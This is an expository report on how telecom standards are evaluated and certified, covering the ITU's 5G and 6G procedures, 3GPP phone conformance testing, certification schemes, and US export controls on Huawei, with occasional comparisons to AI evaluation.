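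Evaluators use simulation for results that depend on many users at once. They place users at random across a virtual network of masts, apply agreed models of how signals weaken and interfere, and calculate what each user would receive. They repeat this many times. The ITU (2017) prescribes simulation for connection density, mobility, reliability and two measures of how efficiently a network uses spectrum.

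Analysis means calculating a value from a formula, which is enough for the peak data rate. Inspection means reading the proposal to see whether it includes a feature, such as support for a particular frequency band.

The peak rate makes a good example because anyone can check it. 3GPP gives a formula in specification TS 38.306, which covers what phones can do. In words, the data rate of one carrier (a continuous block of spectrum) is:

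*layers × bits per symbol × scaling factor × code rate × symbols per second × (1 − overhead)*

Take a carrier 100 MHz wide in the bands below about 7 GHz.

1. 5G divides the carrier into narrow subcarriers, here 30 kHz apart. After leaving margins at the edges, 273 blocks of 12 remain, which makes 3,276 subcarriers.
2. Each subcarrier carries 28,000 symbols per second, so the carrier as a whole carries 91.7 million.
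3. In the densest signal format that Release 15 offers, a symbol represents 8 bits. That gives 734 Mbit/s.
4. At the highest code rate, 948 of every 1,024 bits are data and the rest are for error correction. This leaves 679 Mbit/s.
5. The formula deducts 14% for control signals, leaving 584 Mbit/s.
6. With several antennas at each end, the network can send separate streams, called layers, on the same frequencies at the same time. Four layers give 2,337 Mbit/s, or about 2.3 Gbit/s.

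The scaling factor, which lets a manufacturer declare a less capable phone, is 1 here. The result is about an eighth of the 20 Gbit/s that the ITU required. 3GPP lets a phone combine up to 16 carriers, and nine together reach 21 Gbit/s.

Nine carriers would occupy 900 MHz, far more than an operator normally holds in those bands. Adding carriers would also not be enough to pass, because the ITU requires a peak spectral efficiency of at least 30 bits per second per hertz, and four layers over 100 MHz achieve only 23.4 bits per second per hertz. Eight layers, which the specifications also allow, double the efficiency to 46.7, and five carriers are then enough for 23.4 Gbit/s.

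So the technology passes, but in a configuration that few customers will ever use. Real rates are lower still because most 100 MHz carriers alternate between sending and receiving, which the calculation ignores. The ITU judges what a design makes possible. An AI evaluation could have a similar gap between what a model can do with the best tools and plenty of computing power and what an ordinary user gets from it, although for dangerous abilities the upper figure is the one that matters.

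### Who judged, and who passed

A proponent, meaning a company or standards body that submits a candidate, evaluates its candidate first and sends the results with the proposal. Independent evaluation groups then check those results. Fifteen groups registered for 5G. One withdrew and another never reported, so the ITU received 13 final reports. Some groups have long experience. According to a history on the ITU website, the Canadian group reconvened in 2007 to assess a sixth 3G technology, which the ITU then added to the five it had approved in 1999.

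To qualify, a candidate had to meet the minimum requirements in five test environments, including a crowded indoor space, a dense city and the countryside. Proponents submitted seven candidates by the deadline in July 2019:

| Proponent | Candidate | Decision in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | New Radio (5G's new radio technology) | Accepted |
| 3GPP | New Radio together with 4G-based technologies | Accepted |
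| China | Technically identical to parts of 3GPP's two candidates | Accepted |
| South Korea | Technically identical to New Radio | Accepted |
| TSDSI, India's telecom standards body | A variant of New Radio, later called 5Gi | Accepted |
| ETSI and the DECT Forum | New Radio together with a new cordless technology | Sent back for more evaluation |
| Nufront, a Chinese company | Its own technology | Sent back for more evaluation |

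Four of the seven proposals were 3GPP's work under different sponsors, and the ITU merged the duplicates. All ten evaluation groups that reported on New Radio confirmed it. In a table the ITU compiled, nine of them separately entered "Yes" for the 20 Gbit/s peak rate.

The evaluation groups were not fully independent of the industry whose technology they judged. One belonged to ATIS of the United States and another to TTA of South Korea, which are among the seven partners that own 3GPP. Both groups' reports supported technology that their parent bodies had helped to submit. A third group, the 5G Infrastructure Association (2019), represented the European telecoms industry. The groups worked from published requirements and a published method, which makes a false result easier to expose. But industry engineers were largely checking each other's work, and almost everybody involved wanted New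 Radio to pass.

The two disputed candidates are better evidence that the groups could reach an unwelcome conclusion. Although ETSI is also a 3GPP partner, three of the four groups that assessed the new component of its cordless technology found that it failed the requirements for critical links. The fourth thought it met those requirements but could not tell whether it supported enough sensors.

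The eight groups that evaluated Nufront's candidate disagreed. Five found that it failed for both broadband and critical links, one found that it failed only for critical links, one found that it passed everything, and one reached no conclusion. All eight had the same requirements and guidelines, and they were assessing a written design that did not change between tests. AI evaluators have a harder job, since a model's score can depend on how they prompt it and what tools they give it.

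The ITU returned both candidates to the evaluation stage "on an exceptional basis" rather than rejecting them, and offered to add them to a later edition of the standard if they succeeded. It had treated the missed patent deadline in the 3G dispute in much the same way, preferring to allow more time rather than exclude a technology. ETSI's candidate made it into the standard. Slides published by techUK, a British trade association, list the 5G technologies as New Radioand DECT-NR+, the cordless system, but do not include Nufront's candidate.

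### What became of 5Gi

The slides do not list India's variant, 5Gi, either, although the ITU had accepted it at the first attempt. TSDSI had designed 5Gi for villages far from the nearest mast. Its main change to New Radio was a modified signal that let phones transmit at higher power, to improve weak connections at the edge of large cells. India had already persuaded the ITU to include a rural layout with masts 6 km apart in the test conditions. The ITU relied on two evaluation reports for 5Gi, one of them Indian, and both confirmed that it met the requirements.

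Acceptance did not create a market for 5Gi, India's national variant of 5G. Several equipment makers and Indian operators objected that it would need its own chips and phones, which would cost more and might not work properly abroad. In December 2021, 3GPP agreed to include the useful features of 5Gi in Release 17, and TSDSI stopped developing it as a separate standard.

India arguably got most of what it wanted. It had a real technical need that the larger companies had neglected, and the ITU's open procedure let it press for a solution. The threat of a separate standard probably helped get the features into the common one. In that respect 5Gi did better than China's TD-SCDMA, for which China Mobile had to build a national network.

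### 6G in late 2026

The ITU is preparing to repeat the procedure for 6G (IMT-2030). After drafting the 20 performance requirements, it drafted evaluation guidelines in June 2026 and submission rules in October.

The ITU counts seven of the 6G requirements as new. Lee's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* lists subjects such as positioning accuracy, resilience and sensing (using radio signals to detect objects that carry no device). One new requirement concerns AI, but only how well a network supports AI applications. Evaluators will again use simulation, analysis and inspection, this time in seven test environments.

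According to IEEE ComSoc's *Preliminary Draft New ITU-R WP 5D Report* (2026), a candidate that is a single radio technology will have to pass in at least six of the seven, and must also meet the requirements for either wide coverage or AI. A set of complementary technologies must together cover all seven.

Lee, a Samsung engineer, chairs the ITU group that coordinates the process, and presents this as a sign that the industry trusts Samsung to be objective. As chair, Lee also manages the procedure that will judge technology Samsung is helping to design. This is normal in telecoms, where the companies employ most of the people who understand the subject.

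3GPP's seven partners had promised in a joint statement, 3GPP (2023), to develop 6G together, more than two years before the ITU drafted its requirements. By June 2026, as IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* reports, 3GPP had 14 studies of 6G in progress. Release 21 will contain the first specifications. The FirstNet Authority, which runs the American public-safety network, has published the schedule that 3GPP agreed that month, and it fits the ITU's dates closely:

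| Date | Body | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | ITU | Starts accepting candidates |
| March 2027 | 3GPP | Freezes the service requirements (stage 1) and approves the list of work |
| June 2028 | 3GPP | Freezes the architecture (stage 2) |
| December 2028 | 3GPP | Freezes the protocols (stage 3) |
| February 2029 | ITU | Stops accepting candidates |
| March 2029 | 3GPP | Freezes the machine-readable message formats |
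| June 2030 | ITU | Completes the radio specifications |

3GPP's last freeze falls a month after the ITU's closing date. This should not affect the evaluation much, since a design's performance depends very little on exactly how its messages are encoded. But the schedule leaves little room for delay. For 5G, 3GPP had its first radio specifications ready 19 months before the deadline. The frequencies are also unsettled, and IEEE ComSoc expects states to specify them at a radio conference in Shanghai in October and November 2027, by which time the first candidates may have arrived.

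The ITU has provisionally scheduled its *Workshop on IMT-2030 terrestrial radio interfaces* for 10 February 2027, where proponents and evaluation groups can meet. Anyone may submit a candidate, but most of the industry expects to use 3GPP's, and its outline is already visible. Montojo (2026), Qualcomm's vice president for technical standards, writes in *Building the 6G standard* that 3GPP has made 5G technologies the foundation of the 6G radio. 3GPP still has to decide which enhancements to add and what to require of devices. Its radio group will take up these questions in Boston from 7 to 10 December 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* reports growing pressure on the group to narrow the list of subjects under study.

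## How a phone is tested for conformance

The ITU approved 5G as a design, and other organisations check individual handsets. Genoud (2026), in *Testing the conformance of mobile devices implemented based on the 3GPP standards*, distinguishes three kinds of certification. Regulators require approval before a maker can sell a new device in their country, industry schemes check that the device works as 3GPP specified, and individual operators may add tests for their own networks. The industry schemes get most of their tests from 3GPP.

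### From requirement to test case

One of 3GPP's 16 active working groups, RAN5, exists only to write tests for phones and other devices. It starts work on a feature after another group has finished specifying it, provided enough companies want a test. RAN5's engineers search the specification for requirements, which usually contain the word "shall" or "should". They select the ones worth testing and turn each into a *test purpose*, a statement of one thing to check. They then group related purposes into a *test case* and write out the procedure in prose.

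Suppose a specification requires a phone to confirm that it has switched from one mast to another. The test purpose would be to check that the phone sends this confirmation after a valid order to switch. In the test case, a *system simulator*, equipment that imitates a mobile network, would simulate both masts, send the order and wait for the confirmation. The phone connects to the simulator by cable, or over the air in a shielded chamber if it uses the very high frequencies known as millimetre waves.

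Tests lag behind specifications because RAN5 starts late. In April 2026, 3GPP had recently frozen Release 19, and RAN5's next job was to specify the tests for it. For 6G, 3GPP requires engineers to design each feature so that it can be tested. AI developers could not easily adopt this rule, because a model's abilities come from training rather than from a list of requirements.

### Tests as code

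Two laboratories could read the same written test description and program their simulators differently. To prevent this, 3GPP supplies the protocol tests (those that check the messages a phone exchanges with the network) as ready-made code. A team called Task Force 160 writes it in TTCN-3, a programming language that ETSI designed for testing. A TTCN-3 program sends the phone a message and records a pass if a reply that matches a template arrives before a timer runs out. ETSI's *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality* specifies that certification schemes may use only the task force's versions of these tests.

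3GPP's *Description and Terms of Reference for 2008* dates the task force to June 2000 and counts about 670 approved test cases. By 2026 there were about 7,000, and the task force had 22 experts, based in China, India and four European countries. Member companies second the experts, and anyone can download the code.

The tests themselves must also be checked. Before RAN5 approves a test program, someone must run it on a simulator against a real device, of a kind intended for actual networks, and submit a log showing a pass. If the run exposes a mistake in the code or the written test description, they submit a change request with the log. The two industry schemes, GCF and PTCRB, then accept results only from validated test platforms, where a given simulator has been checked to run a given test correctly.

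This is somewhat circular, because engineers use a phone to validate a test that will later be used on phones. If the phone and the program were based on the same misreading of the specification, the run would succeed and the error would go undetected. Reviewers can check the program against the prose as an independent reference, and failures in other makers' phones can also reveal problems.

Radio tests, which measure the signal itself, rely on written procedures and tables of limits. The main document for 5G phones below about 7 GHz is TS 38.521-1, and its February 2025 edition is 2,095 pages long (ETSI, 2025). The document changes often. ETSI's change log for an earlier edition lists more than 90 changes from September 2023 alone. Many are corrections, and many others are additions for new combinations of frequency bands.

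### How much power may a phone transmit?

A phone's maximum transmit power is one of the simplest things to test. 3GPP's *6.2.2 UE Maximum Output Power*, which covers the 4G version of the test, explains that too much power can interfere with other users and too little shrinks the area in which the phone works.

Engineers state a phone's transmit power in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which 0 dBm is one milliwatt and every additional 3 dB roughly doubles the power. 3GPP's *6.2 Transmitter power* sets the nominal maximum for an ordinary phone at 23 dBm, or about 200 milliwatts. In band n1, where phones transmit at just under 2 GHz, the maximum may differ from this by up to 2 dB either way, so a conforming phone's maximum is between 21 dBm (126 milliwatts) and 25 dBm (316 milliwatts).

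In the test, the simulator keeps ordering the phone to increase its power until the phone can go no higher, and then measures the signal for at least a millisecond. No instrument is perfect, so TS 38.521-1 limits how inaccurate the test system may be. It also adds a *test tolerance* to the upper limit and subtracts it from the lower one. The current values appear in 3GPP's *FR1 MUs up to 7.125GHz* (2025), a request to change other parts of the same tables. For a band n1 channel up to 40 MHz wide, the permitted measurement error and the tolerance are both 0.7 dB:

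- lowest passing reading: 23 − 2 − 0.7 = 20.3 dBm (107 milliwatts)
- highest passing reading: 23 + 2 + 0.7 = 25.7 dBm (372 milliwatts)

The window is wider for wider channels and higher frequencies. Band n78, at around 3.5 GHz, is among the most common for 5G.

| Channel | Range in the specification | Permitted measurement error | Test tolerance | Pass window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band n1, up to 40 MHz wide | 21 to 25 dBm | ±0.7 dB | 0.7 dB | 20.3 to 25.7 dBm |
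| Band n1, 50 MHz wide | 21 to 25 dBm | ±1.4 dB | 1.0 dB | 20.0 to 26.0 dBm |
| Band n78, 100 MHz wide | 20 to 25 dBm | ±1.6 dB | 1.0 dB | 19.0 to 26.0 dBm |

In the first row, the tolerance favors the maker. A phone within the limits will pass even if the instrument is wrong by the full 0.7 dB, but a phone transmitting at 26.4 dBm, 38% more power than the specification allows, could also pass if the instrument reads 0.7 dB low. In the other two rows, the tolerance is smaller than the permitted error, so the maker also bears some risk, because a phone just inside the limit could fail.

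Passing a phone on a doubtful result is sensible, because a slightly strong signal does little harm and failing a compliant phone is expensive. A regulator testing an AI model for a dangerous ability would probably want the tolerance to work the other way, so that a doubtful result counted as crossing the threshold.

The permitted error is much larger at millimetre-wave frequencies, where the test takes place over the air. 3GPP's *F.1 Acceptable uncertainty of Test System (normative)* allows at least ±4.89 dB for a phone-sized device, so a reading could be wrong by a factor of three.

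The companies that sell the instruments help decide how accurate those instruments must be. Keysight, an American maker of test equipment, submitted the 2025 request, which mainly extended existing values to higher frequencies. Its German competitor Rohde & Schwarz asked for more time to evaluate some of the numbers, so Keysight put those in brackets to mark them as provisional. For two bands above 6 GHz, 3GPP describes the existing values as working assumptions based on one equipment maker's analysis. Equipment makers have an interest in these values because lenient ones make cheaper instruments acceptable.

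### When chance affects the result

Receiver tests are less straightforward because radio reception involves chance. The phone must achieve at least 95% of the maximum data rate, which means losing no more than 5% of the data blocks the simulator sends. Chance might cause a good phone to fail or a bad one to pass.

3GPP (2022) deals with this by letting the length of the test depend on the results. A phone that receives the first 67 blocks without an error passes immediately, and one that makes nine errors in those 67 fails. Between those results, the simulator keeps sending blocks until the evidence is strong enough to decide, up to a maximum of 2,364. If the result is still unclear after that many, the phone passes if its error rate is below 6.18%. The designers chose the limits to give 95% confidence that a phone at the 5% limit will not fail and that one with 1.5 times that error rate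 (7.5%) will not pass.

The simulator receives only the phone's acknowledgements, not the data the phone has decoded, so a phone programmed to acknowledge everything would pass. The test can still rely on these acknowledgements because a maker has little reason to falsify them. In ordinary use, the network would not resend damaged blocks that the phone had acknowledged, and the customer would notice.

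### GCF and PTCRB

3GPP writes tests but does not certify phones. It recognises two organisations that do, the Global Certification Forum (GCF) and PTCRB (originally the PCS Type Certification Review Board). GCF is a non-profit that started in 1999. According to GCF's *About*, it is run by its more than 350 members, who come from operators, device makers and the test industry. North American operators founded PTCRB in 1997 to serve their own networks. CTIA Certification, part of the American wireless industry's trade association, administers it.

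Both schemes select from RAN5's test cases according to what the phone can do, so a phone without satellite messaging is not given the satellite tests. GCF also requires field trials for many devices, in which testers use the phone on live commercial networks. A simulator behaves as the specification prescribes, but real networks combine equipment from several manufacturers with settings that each operator chooses. Field trials can therefore expose faults that no single test case covers.

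All testing for GCF must take place at a Recognised Test Organisation (RTO). GCF's *Testing (RTO)* requires laboratories that do conformance tests to be accredited under ISO 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. A laboratory may do only the kinds of test for GCF that its accreditation names. Commercial laboratories also need this accreditation for field trials, while a manufacturer's own field-trial team can instead qualify under ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management.

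The laboratory need not be independent of the phone's maker. Any full GCF member that tests products can apply for recognition, declaring that it understands the procedures and can follow them. Mainwaring (2011) told an ITU seminar that the manufacturer also judges whether its device meets the criteria. The manufacturer first had to show that it was competent to make that judgment and that an outside body regularly reviewed its quality system. GCF certification is therefore closer to a supervised declaration than to an inspection. It works partly because the tests are public and repeatable, so an operator that doubts a result can run the same test on the same model.

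### After a failure

A phone passes a test case only if it passes every measurement in it. If it fails, engineers look for the cause, which may lie in the phone, the simulator or the test itself. The maker corrects a faulty phone, and the laboratory repeats the test. If the test is wrong, the maker or the equipment supplier can ask RAN5 to change it. Neither scheme can fine anyone, and the main consequence of a failure is delay.

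Phone makers run the same tests during development to try to avoid late failures, often on the same model of simulator that the certification laboratory uses. This is considered legitimate because a phone that replies correctly to the simulator will also reply correctly on a real network.

### Why makers submit their phones

Industry certification is legally voluntary, but a maker that wants to sell through operators has little choice. AT&T, for example, requires PTCRB certification for devices on its network. Operators have good reason to require certification, because a phone that transmits at the wrong moment or floods the network with failed requests makes the service worse for their other customers. According to GCF (2015), a common certificate also reduces the acceptance testing that operators would otherwise do themselves. The maker benefits too, because it can show one set of results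 to many operators.

In 2025 GCF certified 674 devices from 106 manufacturers, including phones, wearables, wireless modules and communication units for cars. According to NGMN's *Global Certification Forum*, certification for 5G devices began in April 2019, just as commercial services were starting.

The operators' power depends on their position between the phone and the user. An AI company can reach customers without any operator's consent by putting a model on the internet. If a phone maker could do the same, a certificate would need some other source of authority.

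### Legal approval

A phone with a GCF or PTCRB certificate must still meet a country's legal requirements before it can be sold there. These typically cover health and safety, electrical safety, interference with other equipment and the use of radio frequencies. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorise the model, usually through a private certification body that it recognises. In the European Union, a manufacturer that has applied the relevant standards can generally declare conformity itself and attach the CE mark.

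The legal and industry tests can cover the same part of the phone but measure different things, so a phone could pass either one and fail the other. The power test in TS 38.521-1 measures how strong the signal is. The FCC also limits how much of that energy the user's body absorbs, to 1.6 watts per kilogram of tissue for most of the body.

### Security is a separate matter

A conformance certificate applies to the version the laboratory tested and the behaviour the tests cover. It does not show that the phone is secure, because a phone could answer every network message correctly and still have a web browser flaw that exposes the owner's bank details. The certificate also does not rule out harms such as the smartphone addiction that worried Galmar.

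Equipment inside networks, such as base stations and core-network software, has its own security scheme. The GSM Association (GSMA), which represents operators worldwide, developed the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) with 3GPP and launched it in 2019. Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products, including how it handles newly discovered vulnerabilities. An accredited laboratory then tests a particular product against 3GPP's Security Assurance Specifications (SCAS).

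3GPP's general SCAS document, TS 33.117, applies to many kinds of equipment. Testers scan for network ports that should be closed, search for publicly known vulnerabilities and send malformed messages to see whether the product crashes. Other documents add tests for particular products. TS 33.511, which covers 5G base stations, includes checks that the equipment encrypts traffic and rejects messages an attacker has recorded and replayed.

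The two parts of NESAS set a common security minimum and spare manufacturers from answering a different questionnaire for every operator. But the scheme is voluntary unless a government or customer demands it, and operators decide what to do with the reports. The laboratory tests only one version of a product, while manufacturers keep issuing updates and operators may configure the product insecurely. Testing for known weaknesses cannot rule out unknown ones, and it is unlikely to find a function that a manufacturer has carefully hidden. Conformance tests can be nearly complete because the specification lists what the phone should do, whereas security tests have no complete list of possible attacks to work from.

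### Whose laboratory?

Accreditation is meant to make a test result acceptable wherever the laboratory is. For years, the FCC has accepted tests from foreign laboratories, including many in China. In 2025 it estimated that about 75% of electronic devices for the American market were tested there.

In May 2025 the FCC voted unanimously to stop recognising test laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies that "prohibited entities" own, control or direct. Prohibited entities include companies the US government has already listed as security risks, and a 10% stake held by one of them is enough to disqualify a laboratory. The FCC also asked for comments on extending the restrictions to more laboratories in countries the United States classes as foreign adversaries. In September 2025, as the new rules took effect, it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories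 it described as owned or controlled by the Chinese government.

The FCC can bar a laboratory because of the risk that a foreign government could use its position, for instance to let compromised equipment through, without showing that the laboratory has reported a false result. Other laboratories can easily repeat a radio measurement, which limits the damage a dishonest laboratory could do and also lets a manufacturer replace a barred laboratory at moderate cost.

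The restrictions govern legal approval in the United States and do not change GCF's scheme or 3GPP's test specifications. Chinese and American companies still write the tests together in RAN5, but the American regulator, the FCC, will no longer accept results from some of the Chinese laboratories that test phones. Accreditation could not prevent this, because it certifies that a laboratory is competent, and the FCC objects to who owns the laboratory.

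## Huawei, export controls and the shared standard

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, is among the largest contributors to 3GPP's specifications. In May 2019 the US government barred American companies from sending Huawei most American technology without a licence. At the time, engineers from Qualcomm, Intel and other American companies were meeting Huawei's engineers several times a year to exchange detailed technical proposals. If the restriction covered those proposals, the American companies would have to stop contributing or risk breaking the law.

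### Thirteen months of doubt

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Huawei by adding it to the *Entity List*, which covers organisations that the bureau reasonably believes threaten American national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation most items that American export rules cover, and the bureau's default for Huawei was to refuse. The rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so answering a question in a meeting could count as an export.

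The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) describes how the bureau's rules on standards work changed after it added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the list on 16 May 2019. Six days later the bureau issued a temporary licence that allowed American companies, among other things, to work with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised bodies. In August it removed that permission because, it said, existing rules already allowed such work, and it posted an advisory opinion on its website to explain how. It later withdrew the opinion.

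Technology and telecoms companies asked for firmer rules, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020). From 18 June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let them share technology with Huawei without a licence in order to develop or revise a standard in a standards organisation. The permission covered only the least sensitive technology, which the American control list either omits or includes only for anti-terrorism reasons.

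The department's motive was competitive. It wanted American companies to keep contributing to standards bodies despite Huawei's "pervasive participation" in them, as Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Certain Technologies to Huawei* quotes it. Huawei would still take part if American companies stopped contributing.

The 2020 rule applied to Huawei and its affiliates but not to other companies on the Entity List. Most of the 22 comments the bureau received on the rule complained of continuing uncertainty. A company could not always tell whether another listed organisation was taking part in a meeting. The bureau later accepted that this uncertainty had led American companies to limit their participation in areas critical to national security. In September 2022 it extended the permission to every organisation on the list. The permission also began to cover some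 software and encryption technology, and the interpretation and application of standards as well as their drafting.

### Why publication matters

An export control is meant to keep knowledge from a particular recipient. Requiring a licence can't do that once a document is on a public website, so American rules generally don't restrict published technology. Telecom standards have to be published because manufacturers everywhere need to read them. The legal difficulty arises in the months before publication, when engineers circulate drafts and explain them to each other.

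Under the 2022 rule, a company could share technology with a listed organisation during that period if three conditions held:

- The technology or software was in one of the low-sensitivity categories, or was specifically for encryption.
- The company released it as part of standards work.
- The participants intended to publish the resulting standard.

Suppose a Qualcomm engineer proposes a new signal format to a 3GPP working group and answers questions about it from Huawei. The engineer needs no licence if the technology is in a permitted category. But if the engineer later explains to a Huawei engineer how Qualcomm's chips process that signal, the conversation is a private transfer and the ordinary restriction applies.

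3GPP's practice of posting proposals, meeting reports and specifications on a public website made these conditions easy to meet. Its members could argue from the beginning that their submissions were public information. A body that showed its drafts only to paying members would have had a weaker case.

In 2022 the bureau asked whether the permission was broad enough for other fields, including AI. It would fit an AI evaluation suite badly. Testers often keep their questions about dangerous abilities secret, because developers could train on published ones and some questions might themselves be hazardous. Without an intention to publish, an American laboratory would need a licence to share controlled test material with a listed Chinese developer. The rule also defined a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory", so drafting a binding capability tier might not qualify.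 An AI agreement could most easily follow 3GPP's route for the parts that everyone can safely read, such as threshold definitions and general test procedures.

### Writing together, buying apart

While Huawei and American companies continued to write the same specifications, the market for Huawei's products shrank. Australia excluded the company from its 5G networks in 2018, Britain and Sweden followed in 2020, and Canada did so in 2022. In August 2020 the Commerce Department ended Huawei's temporary licence and tightened controls on goods made abroad with American technology. These controls cut the company off from the foreign factories that made its best chips. In 2021 and 2022 Huawei, which had helped write the 5G standard, launched flagship phones that could use only 4G.

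The restrictions have continued to grow. The FCC has refused new authorisations for Huawei devices since 2022 (Ma, 2026, *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms*). In June 2026 it expanded its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE equipment (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear*). In July it voted to bar any manufacturer's devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese companies (CNA, 2026, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*). Chinese experts whom Ma quotes in the state-run *Global Times* called this protectionism without evidence of a security risk. In October the FCC also voted on Chinese test laboratories (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*).

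Replacing equipment already in use is expensive. The United States has spent more than $5 billion compensating smaller operators, and industry groups put the cost for the European Union at about $40 billion, according to *US Officials Want Allied Control Over 6G* (Neenan, 2026). But the shared standard makes replacement easier, and it allowed governments to exclude Huawei while keeping the technology. An operator that removes a Huawei base station can install one from Ericsson or Nokia, and its customers can keep their phones.

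On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that data centre operators would need a licence to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, as would exporters sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, reports that the department wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing controls by renting chips abroad. Three days later, Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, reported that the FCC had voted to block China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining American numbers directly, citing robocalls and espionage.

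Neither measure targets 3GPP, and the one on computing power matters far more to AI than to phones. The permission for standards work lifts only the Entity List's licence requirement, so an AI company would still face separate controls on advanced chips and their uses. Washington tightened these controls in the same month that the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

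### Counting influence

American officials worry about Chinese influence over the standard as well as over the equipment. *5G没拦住中国，美国又想在6G上使绊* (2026), a report from the state-run China News Service whose title accuses Washington of trying to trip China up on 6G, credits China with 40.3% of the world's 6G patent applications and cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers provided between a third and 40% of Europe's 5G infrastructure. In 3GPP itself, members kept Georg Mayer of Huawei as chair of the senior group responsible for services and system architecture from 2019 to 2023, through the worst of the dispute.

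The patent figure is less impressive than it looks. China News Service does not explain who counted the applications or which technologies the count covered. An application is not yet a patent, and companies can file several for variations on one idea. More fundamentally, nobody can yet know which 6G patents will be standard-essential, because 3GPP has not written the specifications.

Counts of declared 5G patents do not have that last problem, but patent owners make the declarations themselves and standards bodies do not check them. A company has good reason to declare too many patents, since omitting one that turns out to be essential could weaken its claim to royalties.

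Counts of contributions to meetings are just as hard to interpret. They give a corrected typing error the same weight as a new radio design, and may include proposals that the group rejected. A company can also raise its total by splitting one proposal into five. As for leadership posts, a chair can influence the agenda and the order of questions, but has to find consensus among companies that will complain if the chair favours their own employer.

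The dispute over 5G codes is more informative because others opposed what Huawei wanted. 3GPP chose polar codes, which Huawei favored, for control information, but chose LDPC for the much larger flow of user data. That was a substantial result for one company, but well short of control of the standard. 3GPP's limit on the votes of any corporate group and its 71% threshold also make it difficult for a few companies to force a decision through.

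### State direction or ordinary business?

Those who fear Chinese capture of standards bodies argue that a Chinese company's choices are not really its own. *Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, cites the researcher Tim Rühlig, who describes China's standardisation as "state-permeated". In his account, the party-state effectively controls everything that success in standards depends on, including private companies that it treats as national champions. Zhu and colleagues also report a common belief among Chinese policymakers that companies that set standards rank first, those that develop technology second, and those that only sell products last.

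Zhu and colleagues think the usual Western picture of China's standards system is exaggerated. They describe the system as guided by the state, with companies taking a stronger role in recent years, and point out that other governments are intervening more. In 2023 the United States published its first national strategy for standards in emerging technologies. Analysts at a Chinese government think tank now accuse Washington of a "high-intensity government intervention model". However, the study relies mainly on AI policy documents, which are better evidence of Beijing's intentions than of how Huawei's engineers behave in 3GPP meetings.

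An older dispute supports parts of both accounts. In 2003 China planned to require every wireless device sold there to include WAPI, its own alternative to Wi-Fi's security protocol. It argued that the American-led standard exposed users to foreign surveillance. The United States and others called the plan a trade barrier, and the dispute almost reached the World Trade Organization before China compromised. Wi-Fi became the ordinary standard in China too, although government departments there must still use WAPI. China had tried to use its market to promote a national technology, but it gave way when this would have isolated it from everyone else's products.

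The argument is hard to settle because a state champion and an ordinary profit-seeking company would mostly do the same things. Either would send many engineers, promote its own patents and seek chair positions, as Qualcomm did for cdma2000. They would act differently only when the company's commercial interest conflicted with a national one.

In the 2016 argument over 5G codes, Lenovo, another Chinese company, supported LDPC codes at one meeting and Huawei's polar codes at the next. When Chinese internet users learned of this in 2018, they accused Lenovo of betraying its country, and its founder publicly defended its record. Lenovo's initial support for LDPC suggests that nobody was directing all Chinese companies to vote together, though the backlash suggests that they would think harder before dividing again. Chinese participation in 3GPP is probably best understood as commercial competition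 with strong state encouragement, which could become direction if the political stakes rose.

### Could 6G split?

Governments have begun to organise around 6G much earlier than they did around 5G. In February 2024, ten governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Finland, endorsed principles for "open, free, global" connectivity in the *Joint Statement Endorsing Principles for 6G* (NTIA, 2024). NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecoms policy agency, launched a larger initiative with 25 governments in July 2026. NTIA says the initiative advances President Trump's December 2025 memorandum, "Winning the 6G Race" (NTIA, 2026).

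NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026) still advocates an interoperable global system, but adds that "like-minded nations" should shape it. It does not name China. Its practical commitments are modest, starting with a list of contacts and leading to a meeting in 2027. The signatories agree to avoid duplicating industry-driven bodies and leave each government free to take its own position in them. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA "Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security" might influence 6G standards* likewise presents the initiative as working alongside 3GPP and the ITU, not competing with them.

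The signatories could still have influence inside 3GPP. China and India are not signatories, but the other five of 3GPP's seven partners come from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe, and five votes are exactly enough to pass a decision in the partnership's coordination group. Getting those five to vote together would be hard, though, because the partners represent companies more than governments, and Huawei is a member of the European partner, ETSI.

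Both sides have a commercial reason to avoid separate standards. At the July launch event, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, warned that fragmentation among the allies would deprive their companies of the scale they need, according to Neenan. *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment* (Keith, 2026) reports that the deputy commerce secretary made a similar argument for shared standards. Chinese state media also argue against fragmentation. *Competition in the age of 6G* (2026), in the magazine *Beijing Review*, argues that no small coalition can dictate the standard and that fragmentation would raise costs, especially for developing countries. *China ranks among global leaders in 6G patent applications* (2026), from People's Daily Online, credits unified standards with economies of scale and carries a photograph of Qualcomm's prototype 6G device, which made its world debut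 at a trade fair in Shanghai in November.

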